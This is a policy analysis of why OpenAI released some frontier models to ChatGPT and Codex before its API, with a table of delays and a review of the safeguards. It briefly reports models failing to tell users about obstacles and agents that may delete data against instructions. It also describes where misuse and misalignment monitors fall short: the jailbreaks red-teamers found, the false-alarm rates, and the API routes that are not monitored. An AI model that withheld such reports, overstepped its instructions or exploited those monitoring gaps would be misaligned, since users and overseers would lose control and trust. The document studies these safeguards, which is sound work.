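# Withholding API access to frontier AI models: why chat users often get a model before developers do, and what the delay costs independent testing

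## How frontier models reach the public: chat products, coding agents and APIs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of them and keep them on servers they control, which the public reaches over the internet in several ways. Most people use a chat product, the company's own app or website for talking to a model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app. Programmers also use coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, in which a model writes and runs code for them. Businesses and researchers who want a model inside their own software use an application programming interface (API), which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023) defined as "a channel through which programs exchange data and instructions with one another". Customers usually pay for API access by the amount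 of text, and some reach the same models through another company's cloud.

A new model does not always reach chat products, coding agents and APIs at the same time. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex but not yet to API customers, explaining that "API deployments require different safeguards". Six years earlier, OpenAI (2020) offered its GPT-3 models only through an API and gave safety as one of its reasons. An API customer can do things that a chat user cannot, which helps explain how both positions could make sense.

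### One question by two routes

Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. Before the question reaches the model, OpenAI's software puts a system prompt in front of it, containing instructions that OpenAI wrote and the parent normally never sees. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) assigns system prompts, output settings, the interface and telemetry (records of use) to a product layer on top of the model. In a chat product, the company that trained the model also runs that layer. For example, OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT with a content filter built into the interface, separate from the model.

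The parent can choose among a few models and settings, but little else. OpenAI sees the account, the question and whatever the parent asks next. Volume is low because a person has to type, and OpenAI can lower it further with a usage cap, as it did when it gave ChatGPT Plus subscribers GPT-4 in 2023. The parent can stop an answer that goes wrong, and in an ordinary chat nothing more happens until the next message.

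When the same question goes through the API, it comes from a program whose developer has made most of the choices. A sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* consists of a web address, a secret key that identifies the customer, the name of a model and a list of messages. The list holds one user message and no system prompt. The developer decides whether to add one and what to put in it. With GPT-4, OpenAI encouraged developers to use system messages to set the model's style and task, but conceded that these messages were also the easiest way to "jailbreak" the model, or get past its trained limits. Developers could also pin a dated version of GPT-4 that would stay unchanged for about three months, which is convenient for a business and close to a necessity for a researcher who wants to repeat a test.

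When a product uses a model through an API, the model's maker may not know who typed a question. Snap, one of the first customers for the ChatGPT model, used the API to build a chatbot called My AI into Snapchat. A question to My AI reaches OpenAI under Snap's key, so OpenAI receives the text, but Snap holds the user's account. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this arrangement as a layer of outside developers between the model and its end users. When OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications in 2020, it asked developers who their end users would be, which it doesn't need to ask about its own app.

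An API also lets programs use a model at scale. In March 2023, the default API limits for GPT-4 were 200 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program running at the request limit around the clock could send 288,000 requests a day, averaging 200 tokens each. OpenAI also rented out dedicated computing capacity, which it thought worthwhile for customers who used more than about 450 million tokens a day.

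Stopping a task also works differently through an API. A program can feed each answer into the next request and run for hours unattended. The developer can halt it, and so can the end user if the developer has built a way to do so. The model's maker can refuse or slow the customer's requests, or cancel the API key, but it cannot control the customer's software or undo what the program has already done with earlier answers.

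### Coding agents

Codex has features of both channels. Like ChatGPT, it comes with a subscription, and OpenAI runs the product around the model. Sharma reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5-Codex with GitHub reviews and IDE tools* (2025) that usage limits rose with the price of the plan, from "a few focused coding sessions each week" to a full working week. OpenAI also writes the agent's instructions and can change them to correct a model's behavior. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), the newly launched GPT-6.2 models failed more often in two tests to tell the user about an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file, and OpenAI added instructions to Codex that made these omissions rarer. Developers who build their own agents on the API have to write such instructions themselves.

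A coding agent is closer to the API than to a chat product in what it does with its answers. It can read and edit files and run commands. Sharma lists three approval modes for Codex. In the strictest, the agent can only read and needs explicit approval to do anything else. In the middle one, it works freely inside the project folder but asks before going outside it. In the loosest, it can read files anywhere on the machine and run commands with network access. OpenAI had seen GPT-5-Codex work alone on a problem for more than seven hours. The user can stop it at any point but may well not be watching.

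In workplaces and schools, administrators must switch on the GPT-6.2 models before staff or students can use them, according to Infobae.

The boundary between coding agents and the API has blurred since October 2025, when OpenAI released a software kit that lets developers build the Codex agent into their own automated pipelines for testing and shipping software. A program can now start a Codex task without a person. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、コーディングAI「Codex」を正式版として提供開始、SDKとSlack連携を追加* (2025) reported that the kit was open to ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscribers as well as to businesses. Use of a model withheld from the API can therefore still be automated if the model is available in such an agent, though only through OpenAI's product and within its plan limits.

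### Degrees of release

An API delay is the time between a model's general release in a chat product or coding agent and its general release in the API. It is one form of staged release, in which a developer makes a system available in steps and uses the pauses to look for problems. Each step can add a channel, a group of users or, as in OpenAI's original use of the term, a larger model.

A limited release restricts who may use a model, whatever the channel. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reported that Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, and that OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors and researchers a week later. GPT-5.4-Cyber has fewer guardrails for security work, and OpenAI released it through a trusted access scheme, which gives verified users capabilities that OpenAI blocks for everyone else. A limited release can run through the API, so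 selected API customers sometimes get a model before any chat user does.

In all these cases the model stays on the company's servers or its cloud partner's. Releasing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is a much bigger step, because anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. At the opposite extreme, a company can keep a model internal. Outsiders then know only what the company chooses to publish, and may not even know the model exists.

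Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged these options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside research and audits easier but control harder. Hosted access, her term for products like ChatGPT, is one level less open than API access because users can generally do only what the interface allows. Her example of a model moving from hosted to API access is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which reached the API seven months after its hosted release.

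### How the API stopped being the cautious choice

OpenAI first held back a model in 2019, when it restricted the release of the model itself rather than access through an API. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and announced that it would not release the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead, followed by a 355-million version in May and a 774-million one in August, while research partners studied the larger models in private. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019 (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

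During the pauses, partners at Cornell University found that people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It is unclear how much misuse the delay prevented, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

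Critics have also objected to selective early access since staged release began. The EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while withholding it from the public.

For GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights and sold access through an API. It gave three reasons. Sales would pay for its research. Few others could afford to run such large models. And because nobody could predict every use, an API was "inherently safer" than open weights, since the company could adjust access if an application turned out to be harmful. The API opened as a private beta, developers had to pass a review before an application went live, and OpenAI cut off uses such as harassment and spam. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most", which is some support for a method that lets a company respond to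 what it finds.

Shevlane generalized the practice as structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model at arm's length, limits what they may do with it, and prevents them from removing those limits by modifying or copying the model. His early example was GPT-3's API, though he acknowledged that the motive for it was partly commercial. GPT-2 did not qualify because OpenAI had no control over the smaller versions once people had downloaded them.

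In those years, OpenAI was most wary of open-ended applications. It warned that programs that let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt were "especially susceptible to misuse". Shevlane noted that OpenAI wanted to keep developers from building a general chatbot on GPT-3 but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released its own general chatbot, ChatGPT, which it presented as a free research preview that would collect feedback on the model's weaknesses.

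Developers got the ChatGPT model on 1 March 2023, 91 days after ChatGPT launched, though other GPT-3.5 models were already in the API. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had stopped reviewing applications before launch because its automated monitoring had improved, a change that matters more in hindsight. When OpenAI called the API safer in 2020, it approved each customer and each use. By 2023 it had dropped much of that approval, and the API's safety depended more on what the monitoring could catch.

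GPT-4 followed the same order. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it from its release on 14 March 2023, while developers had to join a waitlist, though some were invited the same day. OpenAI attributed the waitlist to limited capacity and did not mention safety. On 6 July, 114 days after the release, it opened GPT-4 to all existing API customers who had a record of successful payments. New developers would have to wait until the end of that month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*.

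With GPT-5.5, in April 2026, safeguards became OpenAI's stated reason for releasing a model in ChatGPT and Codex before the API. One day after the launch, OpenAI updated the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, to describe the safeguards for API use. This reason is consistent with what OpenAI argued in 2020, because an API can be safer than open weights and still riskier than the company's own app. In 2020 the alternative to an API was to publish the weights, and OpenAI had no chat product in which to release GPT-3 first. By 2026 the alternative was ChatGPT and Codex, where OpenAI runs the product layer and knows whose account a request comes from.

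OpenAI does not always delay API access either. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, included API prices, and Infobae reported that developers could already buy access to both models. A Critical rating for cybersecurity does not by itself keep a model out of the API, since OpenAI had given both models that rating. Critical is the higher of the two levels that trigger extra safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

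## Which models reached chat users first, and for how long

From the start of 2025 to December 2026, OpenAI's API delays ranged from zero to almost five months. The API dates below come from OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026), and the launch dates come from its announcements. The table leaves out Google, xAI and Anthropic, so it shows how one company's practice changed, but not how common delays are across the industry.

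| Model | First general release and channel | API release | Delay in days | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025, ChatGPT | 24 or 26 June 2025 | 142 or 144 | None |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025, Codex | 23 September 2025 | 8 | None |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025, Codex | 14 January 2026 | 27 | Enabling API access safely |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026, Codex | 24 February 2026 | 19 | Enabling API access safely |
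| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026, ChatGPT and Codex | 24 April 2026 | 1 | The API needs different safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and API | 29 September 2026 | 0 | No delay |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026, ChatGPT and API | 17 November 2026 | 0 | No delay |

Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, has two possible API release dates. The changelog lists its models under 24 June, but the models have 26 June in their names. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* described them as the same models that ChatGPT used. The starting date also depends on which subscription plan is counted. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the feature for Pro subscribers, and subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan got it on 25 February. The table counts from the first paid plan to get a model. Counting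 from the Plus release would cut the delay to about four months.

### Codex first, with no reason given

OpenAI was releasing coding models in Codex first even before it gave safety as a reason for doing so. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for software work, launched in Codex on 15 September 2025. For developers who ran Codex with an API key, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said only that the model would reach the API "soon". It arrived eight days later, at the same price as GPT-5. OpenAI treated the model as High, the level below Critical, for biological and chemical risk, but did not link that rating to the delay.

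The next model in the line, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, probably reached API developers late too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dates from November 2025, and the model reached the API on 4 December. If the model launched with its system card, as is usual, developers waited at least four days.

A gap of about a week may therefore have been normal for a Codex model, so part of the longer delays that followed might have occurred even if OpenAI had had no safety work to do.

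### GPT-5.2-Codex

Paying ChatGPT users could run GPT-5.2-Codex wherever Codex was available from 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described the model as able to work through large code migrations over long sessions, condensing its record of earlier work as it went, and to turn a picture of a design into a working prototype. OpenAI considered it stronger at cybersecurity than any model it had released before.

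OpenAI illustrated the trend with an example from the previous model. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, had used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex's command-line tool, along with other coding agents, to study a known flaw in React, a widely used framework for building web pages. Asking the model to find the flaw from the published fix did not work, and neither did prompting it many more times. MacPherson then guided it through setting up a test environment and feeding the software malformed inputs. Within a week, this uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities, which React's developers published on 11 December. MacPherson was doing defensive work, but an attacker with the same skills could have guided a coding agent by hand in the same way, which does not require general API access to the model.

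OpenAI told developers that it was "working towards safely enabling access" through the API "in the coming weeks". It did not rate the model High for cybersecurity, but it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, and it had added safeguards to the model and the product. It also began an invitation-only trusted access pilot for security professionals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities responsibly and organizations with a clear professional use for the models.

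The API opened on 14 January 2026, after 27 days. OpenAI's developer account, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI's most advanced coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is now available via API* (2026), called the API version "the same model available in Codex". It cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, 40% more than earlier GPT-5 Codex models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.2 Codex to developers through the Responses API*. The changelog entry describes the model in a sentence and mentions no new safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from it what safety work OpenAI did during the four weeks, which also included Christmas and New Year.

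It is also unclear how much capability developers missed during the delay. GPT-5.2, the model from which OpenAI made GPT-5.2-Codex, had been in the API since 11 December. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) compared the two on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% and GPT-5.2-Codex 67.4%, so on this measure developers already had a model as capable as the one they were waiting for. However, these challenges test isolated skills, and GPT-5.2-Codex may still have been better at sustaining a long attack.

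### GPT-5.3-Codex

The safety case for a delay was stronger with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026. It scored 77.6% on the same capture-the-flag challenges, about ten points above both earlier models. It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

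OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. It applied the rating as a precaution because the model was the first to pass its thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests:

- professional-level capture-the-flag challenges;
- CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications;
- Cyber Range, in which it must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network.

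OpenAI acknowledged that passing all three tests was necessary for a High rating but did not prove the capability, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High level because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. Their different ratings make the gap on that test look larger than it was.

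Paying subscribers could immediately use GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex app, on the command line, in their code editors and on the web, and could redirect it while it worked. OpenAI had used it to build two games over millions of tokens, giving it mostly generic follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug". OpenAI had advertised the model as 25% faster, but one early user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* found it about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and wondered whether heavy load was the cause.

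Codex had its own restrictions. In the cloud version, the agent ran in an isolated container, with no network access unless the user enabled it. OpenAI's systems could also reroute risky-looking requests to the older GPT-5.2. Users who thought their requests had been rerouted by mistake could report it or apply to a new program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Rerouting can work in an API too, but developers who build their own agents decide how tightly to confine them.

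OpenAI wrote that it was "working to safely enable API access soon" for developers, this time without mentioning weeks. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, described the concern as automation at scale. When OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits for defensive security work with its "most capable models", its most capable coding model was not yet generally available in the API.

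One outside company, GitHub, got GPT-5.3-Codex before the general API release. On 9 February, four days after the launch, it began offering the model to paying customers of Copilot, its coding assistant (GitHub, 2026). They could choose it in Visual Studio Code, on their phones, on the command line and in Copilot's coding agent, though business customers needed an administrator to enable it first. For the next 15 days, people could use the model through Copilot while ordinary API customers, including toolmakers that depended on the API, had to wait. This is compatible with a safety reason for the delay, because OpenAI can check a large partner more thoroughly than thousands of unknown developers. But it shows that OpenAI was not insisting on running every product around the model itself.

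The API opened on 24 February, 19 days after the launch. The changelog entry is one sentence and a link, again with no mention of new safeguards. As with GPT-5.2-Codex, the model was available only through the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text models, so researchers using the older one had to adapt their testing software first. The next day GitHub extended the model to Copilot Chat on its website and in the Visual Studio development program. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-5.5, whose system card covers the API safeguards.

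OpenAI held back a related model in the same month for a different reason, limited datacenter capacity. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was a smaller version that could produce more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. OpenAI offered it as a research preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers while the two companies expanded capacity (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, 2026). The changelog, which runs to 24 November 2026, has no entry for an API release of Spark. The table omits Spark because a preview for one plan is not a general release, but the case shows that OpenAI was willing to name capacity as a constraint.

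### Releases without a delay

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was releasing some new models in all its channels at once. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, for the API, ChatGPT and Codex in the same note. In ChatGPT and Codex, Pro subscribers got the model before users on other plans, so some chat users may have received it after developers did.

Developers can also reach the model that ChatGPT currently uses through the API name "chat-latest". This helps them test what chat users are getting, but OpenAI points the name to a new version from time to time, so research that others need to repeat needs a pinned version. OpenAI recommends its standard API models for commercial products.

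Some specialized models go only to approved API customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved organizations on 30 October. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November through Daybreak, its program for vetted security teams. These are limited releases, like that of Anthropic's Mythos, so they are not in the table.

### Stated reasons, risk ratings and the trend

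OpenAI gave safety as the reason for three of the five delays in the table (27 days, 19 days and one day). It gave no safety reason for the longest delay, which was for deep research, or for the long waits for the ChatGPT model and GPT-4 in 2023. If the three delays it attributed to safety are a guide to how long its API safety work takes, a delay of three months or more needs another explanation.

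The delays also became shorter as the cybersecurity ratings rose. The delay was 27 days for GPT-5.2-Codex, rated below High; 19 days for GPT-5.3-Codex and one day for GPT-5.5, both rated High; and zero for GPT-6.2 Astra, rated Critical. OpenAI may have built its API safeguards for the earlier models and then reused them, and the changelog gives some support for this. In June 2026 OpenAI added a dashboard that shows API customers which requests it has blocked, using labels that identify their end users. GPT-6 Astra reached the API on 3 September with monitoring that can stop an agent's conversation for review if the model may be misbehaving. But OpenAI may instead have become less willing to make developers wait, and the dates don't show which explanation is right.

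Like OpenAI, Meta has kept developers waiting. It repeatedly postponed API access to its newest model, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by Mint. Nearly two months after Meta's AI chief had told developers to expect access "soon", there was still no planned date, though a spokesman then promised a release within the month.

OpenAI appears to be delaying API access less than it used to. The two autumn releases in the table had no delay, and the last delay before them was one day. However, seven releases are a small sample, and OpenAI has not promised to release future models in the API at launch.

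## The case for holding back the API until its safeguards are ready

OpenAI's argument for delaying API access starts from its release policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under that policy, Goldman reported, the company will not release a model rated High until it has safeguards against the relevant risk. If the safeguards are ready for ChatGPT and Codex but not for the API, the company can postpone the whole release or release the model only in ChatGPT and Codex at first.

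The argument for making them wait runs roughly like this:

1. An API lets one customer automate requests and send them in very large numbers.
2. The company often cannot see who the end user is.
3. Some protections live in the chat product or coding agent and do not carry over.
4. A short delay is enough to build replacements.
5. Delaying access is easier than withdrawing it once businesses depend on the model.

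OpenAI itself has made the points about scale, end users and product-specific protections, though not all in one place. It implied that a short delay would be enough when it promised GPT-5.5 to developers "very soon". Its GPT-5.5 announcement doesn't mention dependence, but the argument needs that point, because if withdrawing access were easy, OpenAI could open the API at once and close it again if misuse appeared.

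### The GPT-5.5 release

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April 2026, it treated the model as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It said that the API needed different safeguards and that it was working with partners and customers on the requirements for serving the model at scale. In the launch announcement, OpenAI had already set API prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. It also said the model would accept a million tokens at once through the API, compared with 400,000 in Codex.

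The API opened the next day, and OpenAI updated its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) to cover it. The card describes four measures against cyber misuse, in addition to training the model to refuse harmful requests.

One safeguard is a two-tier monitor that runs while the model is answering. A fast classifier checks whether the content relates to cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the answer by threat category, if any applies, and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the blocks to large-scale automated vulnerability research and to chaining several exploits together, unless the user has trusted access.

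Account-level enforcement covers patterns that build up over many requests. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically, and sometimes by hand. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account.

The other two measures are specific to the API. Customers who serve many people can attach a safety identifier to each request so that OpenAI can see which requests come from the same end user. OpenAI also makes arrangements with customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity work or serve coding products. It either keeps content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that its staff can investigate, or exchanges information about threats with the customer. For most customers, who do little cybersecurity work, OpenAI said it was continuing its existing approach.

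Much of this was in place before April. OpenAI described the two-tier monitor and account enforcement in its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, and planned to offer the safety identifier when that model reached the API. The arrangements with high-volume partners seem to be the newest part, and they match what OpenAI said on launch day about working with partners and customers. Most developers probably already had the "different safeguards".

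### Automation at scale

OpenAI's concern about volume follows from its view of how serious cyberattacks work. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it wrote that the risk is best judged by whole operations or campaigns rather than single actions. Every severe past incident it analyzed required consistency, which lets an attacker spread the damage or avoid discovery. Suppose an attacker wants to check 10,000 company websites for one flaw and write a working exploit wherever it turns up. Someone typing into ChatGPT might get through a few sites a day, while a program with an API key could work through the list unattended.

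However, programs could reach GPT-5.5 on launch day without the API. In *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, Willison (2026) called the missing API a "notable omission" because he prefers to run his informal benchmark through one. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex Subscription API*, Willison worked out within hours how Codex's command-line tool logs in, and published a plugin that sends any prompt to the model through the user's own subscription. By the next day, Vaughan was also describing proxies that pool several accounts. OpenAI seemed content with at least the simpler uses, since Vaughan quotes it as wanting people to use Codex and their ChatGPT subscription "wherever they like".

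A defender of the delay can reply that a subscription still limits what a program can do. Each plan has usage caps, and OpenAI's monitors build up a record of the requests from each logged-in account. An attacker who pools ten accounts gets ten times the allowance but has to pay for all ten and keep OpenAI from banning them. An API customer can get more volume from a single account.

This reply is sound, but it implies that API access differs from chat access only in degree. Withholding the API slows attacks that depend on volume, but it does much less against an attacker who needs only a few good exploits and can guide a coding agent by hand, as MacPherson did with React.

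### End users the company cannot see

People had to log in to use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and OpenAI counted strikes against each account. In the API, everyone who uses a customer's product may share one key, as with Snap's My AI. If a startup sells a coding assistant to 5,000 people and one of them tries to write malware, OpenAI has to either tolerate the requests or cut off everyone, unless it has more information about who sent them.

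The safety identifier is meant to solve this problem. The startup gives each end user a stable code, such as a hashed (irreversibly scrambled) email address, and sends it with every request. OpenAI can then block one code without learning the person's name. OpenAI explains the procedure in its guidance on biological and chemical risks, which dates back to GPT-5. OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. If it is confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier and currently cannot unblock it. If an organization keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning email, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model, usually after seven days.

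OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets similar rules for cyber misuse. If a customer supplies end-user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a single user after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organization.

OpenAI recommends that API customers supply identifiers for their end users but does not require it. It seems inconsistent to keep the API closed because end users are unseen, then open it without making customers identify them. OpenAI could reply that the threat of losing all access gives large customers a strong reason to use identifiers. That is probably true of an established business, but the threat is weaker for someone who has just opened an account in order to misuse the API and has no other customers to protect.

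The identifier is also only as reliable as the customer's sign-up process. A blocked user can return with a new email address unless the customer prevents it, which OpenAI asks customers to do. Tracing is harder still when an app serves its own customers through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, because two businesses then separate OpenAI from the user. OpenRouter warns that requests without a user code share one identity per account. One end user can therefore trigger a block that affects the whole account.

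The contrast with chat products is easy to exaggerate, though. A developer who uses the API only for their own work is about as visible to OpenAI as a ChatGPT subscriber. A ChatGPT login is weak evidence of who someone is, and OpenAI asks for much more before it relaxes its safeguards. Individuals who want trusted access must verify their identity, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to add a physical security key. Unseen end users are a real problem when customers resell access or build products for others, but that does not explain why a lone developer or a university lab should have to wait.

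### Protections that stay in the product

The Codex sandbox blocks network access and edits outside the current project by default, both on the user's computer and in the cloud. API customers who build their own agents have to supply an equivalent themselves. OpenAI advises them to check each sensitive action against what the user has authorized, limit file and network access, keep logs, and block actions when nobody is available to review them.

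Other protections carry over to the API only in part. In both ChatGPT and the API, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a policy on when it needs the user's confirmation while operating a computer. But API developers can adapt that policy to their own product, so the same model may need confirmation to send an email in one app and not in another.

Sandboxes and confirmations mostly guard against accidents and against hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads. They do little to stop a malicious user, who can approve commands to run outside the Codex sandbox. The protections aimed at malicious users, trained refusals and the two-tier monitor, run on OpenAI's side for both its products and the API. The argument that the API lacks the products' protections therefore applies more to accidents than to misuse, although the safeguards OpenAI described for GPT-5.5 in the API were mainly about misuse.

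OpenAI also handles flagged requests differently in each channel. The table covers three of its systems, which it introduced at different times during 2026.

| What the system flags | ChatGPT or Codex | API |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cyber misuse | With GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex could reroute the request to the weaker GPT-5.2 | Requests return an error, and the end user or the whole organization can temporarily lose access |
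| GPT-5.6 request that needs an extra safety check | The user can wait for the check or retry with a weaker model | The answer takes longer, or OpenAI blocks it |
| GPT-6 Astra action that may go against the user's instructions | The task pauses, and the user may be able to review the action and continue | The task stops and cannot resume |

Rerouting is a mild response, because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says rerouted users could also regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access program. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let Codex users either wait or switch to a faster, less capable model, and promised that this control would not switch models without telling them. An API customer's software gets an error instead, and its developer has to decide what to show the user.

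A natural objection is that the API is the stricter channel in this comparison. An error stops an attacker more completely than a weaker model's answer does, so API customers do not seem to lack protection against misuse.

But the harsher response makes false alarms more harmful, and OpenAI's monitor produced many of them. When OpenAI tested the reasoning tier for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples, it caught 77.8% of the high-risk prompts and 88.8% of the high-risk answers. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were truly high-risk. The test didn't measure accuracy on ordinary traffic, but the results show why a company might not want to connect the same monitor, with the same settings, to every API customer's product. A false alarm in Codex meant a somewhat weaker answer, while one in the API could mean an outage for a business and all its users. OpenAI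 needs time to choose thresholds that suit the API, which may be the best argument that the API needs different safeguards and not just more of them. OpenAI says its enforcement thresholds vary by product but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot check how far they differ.

GPT-6 Astra has a separate monitor for misalignment, which looks for agents that misread their instructions, for example by deleting data the user wanted to keep. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described this difference two days before the release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported it the same day. OpenAI can put a question on the screen in its own products but not in a customer's software. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*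 suggests that API customers build their own review page, though a conversation stopped in the API still can't resume. Chat users can't always continue either. On mobile, for instance, OpenAI sometimes cannot explain what it detected, and the chat ends.

Coverage also varies within the API. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor can stop a conversation in the Responses API only if the customer uses certain features that let OpenAI link the next request to the same conversation. Without them, the customer can receive alerts, but the agent keeps running. The monitor does not cover Chat Completions, the older interface. Even where it can stop an agent, it reviews actions only after they happen, so the agent may already have deleted files.

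These gaps are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which announced misalignment monitoring for "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. Both statements can be true only if Astra cannot use tools through Chat Completions, or if the coverage changed after launch. Either way, OpenAI opened the API for Astra before every protection had a full replacement, and some API routes had less monitoring than others.

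### What a one-day delay can show

The GPT-5.5 API delay is the clearest case of OpenAI giving a safety reason for a delay and then describing the safeguards. It is also the shortest such delay on record, which limits what can be learned from it.

A day is enough to finish an agreement with a large customer, test final settings or get internal approval, but not to design, build and test a monitoring system. Since the monitor, the account enforcement and the safety identifier all predate the launch, OpenAI was probably completing work that was already well advanced. The GPT-5.5 release therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that a short delay can be enough when most of the safeguards already exist. It provides almost no evidence about how long a company starting from scratch would need. OpenAI could more plausibly have built safeguards during the delays of 27 and 19 days for the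 two earlier Codex models, but it published less about what it built then.

The delay is also not proof that the finished safeguards worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, could not verify their final configuration. OpenAI would have learned little about how people were misusing the model from a single day of use in ChatGPT and Codex, so the delay makes more sense as time to finish preparations than as time to learn from early users.

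OpenAI could also have held back GPT-5.5 everywhere for one more day and released it in all channels together. A defender can reply that chat users would have waited for no benefit, because their safeguards were ready. But what counts as "ready" is partly a choice. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that would get past its monitor on all six harmful test requests. They found six such jailbreaks. Other testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI decided not to delay the Codex launch over the jailbreaks and to fix them later. API customers waited another 19 days. Someone who accepts the point about scale can defend this, since a known gap does more harm when a program can exploit it thousands of times. Even so, OpenAI was comparing risks across channels rather than applying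 one fixed standard of readiness.

OpenAI's later releases weaken the idea that the API always needs extra time. Over several weeks in summer 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra* then announced access for a limited set of organizations, with ChatGPT and the API both to follow over the coming days. The safety work was substantial, and it held back the model in ChatGPT as well as the API. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI even reversed the usual order for a time, and its guidance described the extra checks in Codex and the API before the model reached ChatGPT.

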